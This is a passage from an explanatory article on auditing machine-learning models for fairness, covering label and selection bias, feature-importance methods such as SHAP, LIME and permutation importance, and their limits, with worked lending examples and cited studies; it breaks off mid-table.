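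They then used US Census Bureau survey records for California, a dataset for which nobody knows the true pattern. One task was to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000, which was true of 20% of Hispanic workers and 50% of white workers, the lowest and highest shares of any group. Adding race and ethnicity as an input improved the predictions only slightly, and the other inputs explained much of the difference in performance between groups. This task therefore looks closer to covariate shift.

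The other task was to predict whether people with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, and the other inputs generally did not explain the gaps. People with the same recorded details evidently had different chances of having public insurance depending on their race or ethnicity, but the test can't show why.

### What a controlled comparison leaves open

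A model can predict badly and still have a T of zero, because any model that uses only income treats people with the same income alike. In the lending example, 70% accuracy for lower-income applicants might be the best that anyone could achieve, or the lender might have trained the model on too few of them. If a better model reached 80%, the gap between groups A and B would fall from 9 points to 4.5, while T would stay at zero.

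Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate errors caused by poor fit from those that would remain with the best possible model. Controlling for the score has the same weakness, because a very crude score can still be calibrated. In the income task, predictions were miscalibrated for a combined group of 8,910 Native American, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suspect the shared model fitted this group poorly because the group was so small. They recommend controlled evaluation alongside ordinary splits.

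Explaining a gap also doesn't justify it. Group B's lower incomes might result from discrimination by employers. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proposes that an expert in the field examine each way group membership affects the data and decide whether it is fair.

### A health model that passed the wrong test

All these comparisons assume that the labels record what the decision-maker cares about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial model for which this assumption was false. US health systems use it to choose patients for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, models of this type assess about 200 million people a year.

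The researchers obtained scores and health records for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

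The model looked fair when judged against that label, and a test of calibration by race would have found little wrong. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the threshold for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Counts of diagnoses can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

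This happens because the health system spends less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, by an average of $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers, such as transport and demands from work or childcare, as well as lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates how ill black patients are.

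To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the share of black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models that differed only in the label.

| Label | Share of all costs among the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions among the top 3% | Black patients among the top 3% |
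|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of black patients in the top group, and made the model only moderately worse at identifying expensive patients. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who actually enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

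The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the original model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen the target can certify an unequal policy. The case supports this argument, although they credit a better label with the rise to 46.5%. That figure comes from the simulation, and the best retrained model reached 26.7%.

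### Label bias in other fields

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) defines label bias as the result of training on a stand-in that systematically differs from the outcome of interest. For example, an employer might train a hiring model on performance reviews, but managers may underrate women. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed the standard datasets for studying fairness in real decisions and found label bias in 69% of them. The COMPAS analyses have a related weakness, because their label is a new arrest, and arrests depend on policing as well as crime.

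A decision-maker can also influence the label. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank that sets interest rates with a separate, older model. If that model sets higher rates for one group, people in that group will find their loans harder to repay. The invented lender's base rates of 80% and 60% could partly reflect the interest it charges, and no comparison of decisions with labels would reveal this.

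Correcting the labels in the test data can change whether a model appears biased. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes research by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination in hiring. Models that looked unbiased on ordinary measures had a 10% disparity after the researchers corrected the test labels.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test that doesn't need a corrected label, which is usually unavailable. It checks whether a model's scores predict acceptable outcomes, such as a student's grades, better than they predict something the model should not be measuring, such as race. The evaluator first recalibrates the scores for each outcome so that the comparison is fair. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive, but as a reason to re-examine what the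 model is predicting. The health-cost model was good at predicting costs, so it might well have passed. The test therefore can't replace a comparison with patients' actual health.

### People missing from the data

Selection bias arises when some people or their outcomes are more likely to be recorded than others. Fawkes and colleagues found it in 85% of the datasets they reviewed. In lending, the outcomes of refused applicants are missing.

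If the invented lender knew the outcomes only for people it approved, it would have 6,240 cases from group A and 1,060 from group B. Everyone in those records received a loan, so the true positive rate would be 100% for both groups. The real rates are 90% and 75%, but the calculation would omit the 300 people in group B whom the lender wrongly refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the equal opportunity gap is always zero when evaluators measure it only among accepted people.

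Testing a new model on people whom an older process accepted can also mislead, though it is less obviously circular. Suppose past loan officers approved members of group B only if their applications were exceptionally strong. The group's good borrowers in the records would be unusually easy to recognise, so the new model would find most of them. It would miss many more of the group's good borrowers among all applicants. Kallus and Zhou (2018) proved in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that, under such conditions, a model adjusted to have equal error rates across groups on the records will still disadvantage the group that faced harsher screening in the past.

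They illustrated this with records from New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. Their model predicted whether a person was carrying a weapon, and they adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the records. They then reweighted the records to match the racial make-up and geography of the city's population. The rate stayed at 11% for white people but rose to 14% for black people, 15% for black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that people whom the police stopped resembled others of the same race in the same precinct. That is doubtful, since officers chose whom to stop, but the example shows that a model with equal error rates across groups in the records can have very different rates across those groups in the city.

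Selection that depends on the outcome is harder to correct. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of negative cases from both groups, but 50% of positive cases from one group and 25% from the other. Something similar could happen if ill people often failed to reach a hospital, especially in one group. If half of each group were truly ill, the remaining records would show illness rates of 38% and 24%. A model trained on those records would underestimate the risk in both groups, and by more in the group with more missing patients. Yet it would appear well calibrated when tested on the same records.

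Lenders that keep the applications they refuse can reduce the problem by giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones, provided that the recorded details account for the earlier decisions. They can also predict the missing labels, but Valdrighi and colleagues show that the resulting error depends on how many people the lender refuses. The invented lender refuses 22% of group A and 47% of group B. If its predictions of repayment were 10 points too low for refused applicants in both groups, the estimated base rate would fall by 2.2 points in group A and 4.7 in group B, creating a false difference of 2.5 points. Approving a few applicants at random would provide real outcomes, but some of those applicants would not repay.

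Fawkes and colleagues calculated how much several measures could change if the data were biased. Even small problems with the labels or the selection of cases could make a result uninformative. Demographic parity, which compares only approval rates, was the most robust measure, and those based on precision were the most fragile.

Approval rates cover only people who apply. If women know that a firm rarely hires women, many won't apply, and the firm may hire the few who do at the same rate as men. Fawkes and colleagues point out that the firm would look fair when judged against its own applicants. To detect the problem, an evaluator would have to compare those applicants with everyone looking for similar work.

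## Measuring how much each input matters

Comparing groups doesn't show which inputs contribute to a gap such as the lender's. Permutation importance, Shapley values and LIME are common ways to measure input importance, and developers can also use the resulting scores to explain the gap.

### Permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman described permutation importance in 2001. It measures how much accuracy a trained model loses when one input stops carrying information:

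1. Measure the model's accuracy on the test set.
2. Shuffle one input's values among the test cases at random and leave everything else unchanged. An applicant might now have somebody else's income but keep their own postcode index.
3. Run the same model on the altered cases and subtract its new accuracy from the original figure.
4. Repeat with several shuffles, average the results, then restore the input and move on to the next one.

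Suppose shuffling income lowers the lender's accuracy from 84.2% to 77.2%, and shuffling the postcode index lowers it from 84.2% to 83.2%. The importance score is then 7 points for income and 1 point for the postcode index.

The scores describe the whole model, not any one applicant, and they don't show whether a high value of an input helps or hurts. An input that changes many decisions without making them more accurate can score close to zero. Correlated inputs can also look unimportant, because the model gets similar information from the others.

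### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to individual predictions under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the inputs as the team members and the model's output for one person as the earnings to be divided.

The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills each gap with values from other people and averages the results. The effect of an input can depend on which others are already known, so its Shapley value is the average effect over every possible order:

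φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include input i, and v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S are known. The sum covers every such set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose the lender's model used only income and the postcode index, and gave one applicant a score of 51%.

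| Inputs known | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Income | 66% |
| Postcode index | 71% |
| Both | 51% |

If income comes first, it lowers the score by 10 points and the postcode index lowers it by another 15. If the postcode index comes first, it lowers the score by 5 points and income lowers it by another 20. Each input's Shapley value is the average of its two effects, which is −15 points for income and −10 for the postcode index. Together they add up to the full drop from 76% to 51%.

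Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always have the same effect receive the same value.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes the output receives zero.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two models' scores, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two models.

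Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a slightly different list of axioms, which includes consistency. Consistency means that an input's value can't fall if the model changes so that the input's effect is at least as large as before in every combination. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the axioms give a unique answer only after someone has chosen how to calculate v(S), and that this choice also affects the result.

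Exact calculation becomes impractical as inputs are added. Three inputs form 8 sets, but 30 form more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets. To describe the whole model, developers calculate the values for many people, often drop the plus and minus signs, and average the results.

### Local linear approximation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It assumes that even a complicated model behaves simply if we look only at cases close to the one we want to explain. It works as follows:

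1. Create many altered versions of the case, for example by deleting random words from a document.
2. Run the model on each version and record its output.
3. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to these outputs, using no more than a chosen number of inputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The linear model g is the one that minimises the weighted error:

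Σ exp(−D² ÷ σ²) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the original model's output for an altered version z, D is the distance between z and the original case, and σ controls how quickly the weights shrink.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that its prediction for one post depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out posts contained the same pattern, so testing accuracy on them did not reveal this spurious correlation.

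LIME's explanation can be wrong if the model's behaviour changes sharply among similar cases. Developers can check for this by measuring how well the linear model matches the original model on the altered versions. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights can produce contributions that don't add up to the model's output. With a different set of weights, the same kind of regression produces Shapley values.

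| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | A trained model, labelled test cases and a performance measure | The performance lost by shuffling each input | The whole model |
| Shapley values | A trained model, one case and a sample of other cases | A positive or negative contribution for each input | One decision, or the whole model after averaging |
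| LIME | A trained model, one case and a measure of distance | The coefficients of a simple local model | One decision |

### Which inputs produce a gap between groups

An input can matter little overall and still cause much of the difference between groups. Suppose the lender uses a linear score, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Each input is standardized to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all applicants. Group A's average is higher than group B's for every input.

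| Input | Weight | Gap between group averages | Contribution to score gap | Share of score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Years at address | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 18% |
| Postcode index | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 47% |
| Total | | | 0.85 | 100% |

The postcode index has the smallest weight but accounts for nearly half of the gap, because the groups differ so much in where they live. A developer who looked only at the weights would investigate income first.

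Shapley values give the same answer. Lundberg and Lee note that in a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the person's value for that input minus the average value. The average postcode index is 0.4 in group A and −1.6 in group B, so it adds 0.08 to the average score in group A and subtracts 0.32 in group B, a difference of 0.40.

This calculation explains a gap in scores, but the gap in approvals also depends on the threshold. A developer who cares about equal opportunity could repeat the calculation using only applicants who repaid.

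### Splitting the gap in a complex model

A complex model's Shapley values add up to its output, even though the model has no fixed weight for each input. Developers can average each input's Shapley values within each group and subtract one group's average from the other's. These differences add up to the gap between the groups in the model's average output. SHAP, the software package based on Lundberg and Lee's work, includes a function that plots the differences.

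The averages have to keep their plus and minus signs. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts high incomes from the Adult census data. Sex seemed to matter about equally for men and women when the signs were ignored, but the signed averages showed that it lowered women's chances of a favourable prediction.

SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* tests the method on 10,000 simulated borrowers, among whom men and women are equally likely to default. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes, the model rates women as riskier, and the method correctly attributes the gap to reported income. The result would look the same if women really did earn less, so the method can't show whether the income data are wrong.

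Another simulation contains two opposing errors. Under-reported job histories make women look riskier, while under-reported defaults make them look safer. The model picks up the second error through an invented "brand X purchase score", which correlates with sex. Average predicted risk is about the same for men and women, but the split reveals both effects. Women who don't shop at brand X still receive worse scores than they should.

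Adding sex to the model moves the brand X effect to sex but leaves the job history effect where it was. In the simulation, this distinguishes an error in the labels from an error in an input. The test would be less conclusive with real data, because the effect of sex could also reflect a true difference in default rates.

Developers can also split other measures among the inputs. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) designed Shapley values that add up to the demographic parity gap. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) split a gap in true positive rates and added significance tests. Its model used four inputs from the Adult data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The share of high earners it correctly identified was about 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. The table converts the paper's results to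 percentage points. A positive number means that the input widens the gap.

| Input | Contribution to the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 18 to 25 |
| Weekly working hours | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Years of education | 3 | −2 to 8 |
| Marital status | −15 | −22 to −8 |
| Total | 24 | 20 to 28 |

Marital status helped the model find high earners of both sexes, but it helped more with women and so narrowed the gap. Begley and colleagues had found that marital status was a major source of the demographic parity gap in the same data. Both the models and the measures differ, and an input can widen one kind of gap while narrowing another.

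Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with four alternatives to the Shapley value, none of which guarantees that a useless input scores zero. All five methods found that age and working hours widened the gap, but age's share of the gap ranged from 54% to 170%. The share can exceed 100% because other inputs offset part of age's effect. The direction of an input's effect is therefore more dependable here than its exact size.

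Even an exact split doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed an input. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) warns that these methods ignore possible causal links between inputs. If living in a district with poor transport lowers people's incomes, the split credits the resulting part of the gap to income, not to the postcode index.

### Fair importance scores

A more direct approach is to remove an input and see whether the gap shrinks. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, define the score as

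fair importance = gap without the input − gap with the input

A negative score means the input makes the model less fair. The researchers either delete the input (occlusion) or shuffle its values (permutation), then train a new model. Ordinary permutation importance keeps the original model, so it measures what that model relies on. Retraining shows what a developer would get by building the model without the input, and the new model may make more use of a correlated input.

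Training a new model for every input is slow when there are many inputs. For the occlusion score, the researchers instead train 2,000 small models, each on a random 20% of the people and 20% of the inputs. To score an input, they compare the average gap among models trained without it to the average gap among all the models. This is much faster, but the small models may behave differently from the one the developer plans to use.

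The first test of both versions used simulated data with 1,000 cases and ten inputs. Five inputs affected the label, and two of those were also correlated with the sensitive attribute. Both versions correctly gave those two strongly negative scores.

They then applied the occlusion version to two real datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute. In the Adult data, on 45,222 people, the input that harmed fairness most was whether a person was recorded as a husband. Weekly working hours also harmed fairness but improved accuracy, so removing them would trade accuracy for fairness. In the German Credit data, on 1,000 borrowers, the length and size of the loan improved accuracy without harming fairness. These results are plausible, but nobody knows the correct scores for real data, so the simulation is the stronger test.

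*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about a model's bias changes people's decisions. The study asked 48 people without legal expertise to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations accompanied by a chart of the model's possible ethnic bias. Decisions made with the charts showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than unaided decisions, but only marginally less than decisions made with recommendations alone. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment tests how people respond to a warning but can't show whether an accurate warning helps more than a false one.

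### Inputs that matter more in some groups

Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for the groups in which an input's importance is most unusual. They illustrate the idea with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Suppose schools steer bright students towards finance in the majority and towards mathematics in a minority. A model that looks for finance students will find most of the bright students overall, but will miss those in the minority. The measure is

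importance disparity = | average importance in the group − average importance for everyone |

The search resembles the one Kearns and colleagues use to detect fairness gerrymandering, but here the second model is used to find people with unusually high or low importance scores. The user also sets limits on the group's size. The researchers then check the disparity on data they didn't use in the search.

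Tests of the method used records of school students, COMPAS defendants, bank customers and people in US census surveys, with importance measured by LIME, SHAP and two other measures. In about half the cases, combining attributes revealed larger disparities than any single attribute. In the census data, LIME's average importance score for age was 225 times higher in one group than in the whole population. This ratio exaggerates the difference because the average for the whole population was very close to zero.

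In the COMPAS data, the number of previous offences mattered much more than usual for a group that made up about 9% of the training data and consisted largely of Native American and black men. Yet accuracy for the group was only about 1% lower than for everyone, and the false positive rate was about 1% higher. Training a separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7% and cut the false positive rate by 7.5%.

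An importance disparity can occur even when a model applies the same rules to every group. In the linear lending example, the average contribution of the postcode index is −0.32 in group B and zero across all applicants, a disparity of 0.32. The weight is 0.2 for everybody, so the disparity comes entirely from where people live. Chang and colleagues accept that a large disparity doesn't guarantee unequal error rates or approvals, although many of the groups they found had both.

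Later work extends this comparison. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) scores each input by how much its contribution differs between a majority and a minority group of students. Day or evening attendance showed by far the largest difference, followed by course and gender, while family background showed almost none. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe MESD, which measures how much explanations differ between intersectional groups. It uses shrinkage to stabilize the results for small groups and gives extra weight to the worst ones.

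### Why an omitted attribute scores zero

The lender's model doesn't use group as an input, so the importance of group is zero however large the gap between groups. Shuffling a column the model doesn't use can't change its accuracy. In the Shapley formula, v(S ∪ {i}) equals v(S) for every set S, so each term is zero. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) states this as a formal property of SHAP. LIME also measures no effect, because changing the attribute leaves the output unchanged.

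The Shapley result depends on filling in missing inputs independently of the known ones, as software commonly does. If the software instead used values from similar people, the group input could receive some credit for the information it carries about income or postcode.

A score of zero means that the model doesn't use the attribute directly, but its outputs can still be related to it. Begley and colleagues retrained a model on the Adult data until sex had no direct influence and its importance score fell to zero. The new model still made the same prediction as the original for more than 98% of people in the test set. The demographic parity gap fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points, because the new model relied more on marital status and family relationship.

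Papanikou and colleagues trained models with and without sex as an input on the Adult data, which date from 1994, and on 2023 census data from California and Louisiana. The table shows how much more often each model predicted a high income for men than for women.

| Data | Gap with sex as an input | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.5 points | 15.2 points |
| California | 10.8 points | 6.4 points |
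| Louisiana | 25.6 points | 12.9 points |

Removing sex as an input halved the gap in Louisiana but barely changed it in the Adult data, where marital status and family relationship are closely correlated with sex. An importance score of zero for sex would be correct for all three models in the last column, so it can't distinguish between these results. To tell them apart, a developer has to measure the remaining gap and test whether other inputs are acting as proxies for sex.

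## When importance scores miss bias

Importance scores can mislead even about inputs the model receives, often because those inputs are correlated. To see how much this matters, researchers have planted known biases in models and checked whether explanations help people find them.

### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a lender's model takes two inputs, location and group. Location is 1 for applicants in the north of a city and 0 for those in the south. Group is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Half the applicants are in group A and live in the north, and the other half are in group B and live in the south, so the two inputs are always equal. The model approves everyone in the north and does not use group.

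*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a pair of inputs like this to compare two versions of the Shapley value. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and averages 0.5. For an applicant whose inputs are both 1, the output is 1, so the two Shapley values must add up to 0.5, the difference between that output and the average.

To fill in an unknown input, the interventional version draws a value from all applicants, while the conditional version draws only from applicants who match the known inputs.

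| Inputs known | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Location | 1 | 1 |
| Group | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. If we know that the applicant is in group A, the interventional version still draws her location from everyone, and half of them live in the south. The conditional version draws it from group A, whose members all live in the north. Each Shapley value averages the input's effect when it comes first and when it comes second:

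Interventional: location = ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5, and group = ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

Conditional: location = ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25, and group = ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

The interventional values measure how the output would change if somebody changed one input and nothing else. Changing an applicant's recorded group would not affect the output, so group gets zero. The conditional values measure how much we learn about the output from knowing an input. We can tell exactly who gets a loan from group alone, so it shares the credit equally with location.

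An auditor who saw only the score of zero might miss that the lender refuses everyone in group B. The conditional values would alert the auditor to a problem, but they would be the same if the model used group and ignored location, so they can't show which input the model relies on.

Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional version because a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) found that interventional values were better for working out how to change a model's prediction, while conditional values recovered more of the truly relevant inputs in an experiment on gene activity. The two versions give the same values when the inputs are independent.

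In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22. One difficulty is that conditional values depend on which inputs the auditor lists. Consider the applicant whose score fell from 76% to 51%, with income contributing −15 points and the postcode index −10. Suppose income is unrelated to postcode, and the postcode index matches group exactly. If the auditor adds group to the list, the conditional values become about −16.7 for income and −4.2 each for the postcode index and group. The postcode index now seems less than half as important, although the model and its decisions are the same.

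One proposed solution gives all the credit to whichever input causes the other. Kumar and colleagues object that the results then depend on how much the auditor already knows about cause and effect.

Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, also warn against concluding that a model is unbiased because a sensitive attribute has a low score. They connect the inputs in a network, weight each connection by how strongly the two inputs correlate, and spread the SHAP scores through it. An attribute with a low score can then gain importance from the inputs it correlates with. This can flag a possible problem, but a correlation between two inputs doesn't show that the model uses that correlation to anyone's disadvantage.

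### Testing a model on people who do not exist

Permutation importance has a related problem. In the lending example, shuffling the group column gives about half the applicants a combination that never occurs in the training data, such as living in the north and belonging to group B. The data therefore don't determine how the model should treat these applicants.

Suppose everyone in the north repays and nobody in the south does. The table compares three models that are all 100% accurate.

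| Whom the model approves | Accuracy lost by shuffling location | Accuracy lost by shuffling group |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the north | 50 points | 0 points |
| Anyone in group A | 0 points | 50 points |
| Anyone in the north who is also in group A | 25 points | 25 points |

All three models make the same decision about every real applicant. An auditor would still conclude that the first ignores group, the second relies on it entirely and the third relies on it partly. Each conclusion is right about the model's formula, but the models' decisions differ only for combinations of inputs that no real applicant has. Interventional Shapley values have the same weakness, because they also combine one person's known inputs with other people's values for the rest.

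Less extreme versions of this problem occur in real data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) points out that shuffling can create records of retired children and of people who finished school before they were born. Kumar and colleagues describe an input that is the product of two others. Changing any one of the three alone creates an impossible case.

How much this distorts the scores depends on the type of model. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines a simulation with ten inputs, two of them correlated, in which the correct order of importance is known. It argues that shuffling gives misleading scores when a flexible model has correlated inputs. A linear model applies the same weights everywhere, so its behaviour on the strange cases shuffling creates is predictable, while a flexible model might do almost anything.

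*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes three ways to restrict the shuffling so that altered cases stay closer to real ones. The restricted scores were much better at identifying the inputs that mattered. But no such restriction could tell the three lending models apart, because changing anyone's group creates a combination of inputs that no real person has. The data can't show which of two inputs a model uses if the two always agree.

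### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that widely used importance scores can fail even when the inputs are independent. Their theorem concerns how a model's output responds to small changes in a single case, such as whether an applicant's score would rise or fall if she earned slightly more.

The theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the full change in the model's output from its average. If a model adds together a separate function of each input, a linear method gives each input a score that depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients measures the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case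 to the real one.

Two assumptions also apply. First, the input must be able to take a range of values around the person's own, and the comparison data must include some values outside the range being asked about. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near this person and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

Now suppose somebody uses only the importance scores to decide which of two things the model does near this person, such as raising or lowering the output as income rises. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognising the second. Both refer to the hardest model of each kind. The theorem states that

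specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No method of reading the scores can guarantee better results than tossing a coin, which gives 50% for each, or always giving the same answer, which gives 100% for one and 0% for the other.

A model with one input shows why. Completeness means that the importance of income must equal the applicant's output minus the average output.

| Applicant's output | Average output | Importance of income | Effect of earning slightly more |
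|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | +10 points | Output rises |
| 60% | 50% | +10 points | Output falls |
| 60% | 50% | +10 points | No change |
| 60% | 70% | −10 points | Output rises |

The average depends on people whose incomes may be very different from this applicant's. A flexible model can make any predictions for those people without changing its predictions for inputs close to hers, so the importance score can take any value, regardless of how a small change in her income would affect her prediction. A positive score doesn't mean more income would help her, and a score of zero doesn't mean income has no effect.

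This result concerns the worst case, and real training might rarely produce such models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They sampled 20 test cases from each dataset, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the model's output changed. They then checked whether importance scores could predict the direction of the change or identify the inputs that had the most effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and two methods based on the model's gradient (its rate of change at a point) sometimes did much better on tables. No method did much better than chance on images.

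The theorem does not cover every case. In a linear model, the scores show the effect of a change, and for a tiny change the gradient is reliable. The theorem also assumes that an attribute has a range of nearby values, which excludes attributes with only two recorded values, such as sex in many datasets.

The simplest way round the theorem is to change the input and run the model again. If the output can't change faster than a known limit L, then n runs at random points within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

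1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ Lδ)ⁿ

With L equal to 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten pixels would take roughly 20,000 runs. For a yes-or-no attribute such as sex, one extra run is enough, although changing only that attribute can create another impossible person, such as a woman recorded as a husband.

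The theorem doesn't count against using importance scores to divide up a gap between groups by input. The gap is a difference between average outputs, and complete scores are designed to add up to that kind of total. But a lender shouldn't use the same scores to tell a refused applicant what to change.

### Planting a known bias

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately biased models so that they could test explanations against a known answer. They trained neural networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. For the biased versions, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, which the model sorts by bone age, that class was children before puberty.

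The researchers then added the same mark to images that the model had placed in other classes. They called a model biased if it switched to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

Four methods produced heatmaps showing which pixels mattered most. The table gives their similarity scores for the tagged hand X-rays, where 1 means identical, above 0.75 is high and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The ideal heatmap highlights only the tag.

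| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model and ideal heatmap, tagged images | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model and ideal heatmap, tagged images | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Biased and normal models, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the heatmaps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but they also highlight it, only somewhat less, when the model ignores it. On the dog photographs, the gradient method's heatmaps were closer to the ideal for the normal model (0.76) than for the biased one (0.71). So a developer who saw a highlighted tag couldn't safely conclude that the model was using it.

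The last row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Three of the methods gave noticeably different heatmaps for the two models. A developer with both models might investigate the difference, but developers usually have only one, and nothing in its heatmaps points to a tag that isn't in the images. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

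Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings for the biased model.

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
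| None | 4 | 4 |
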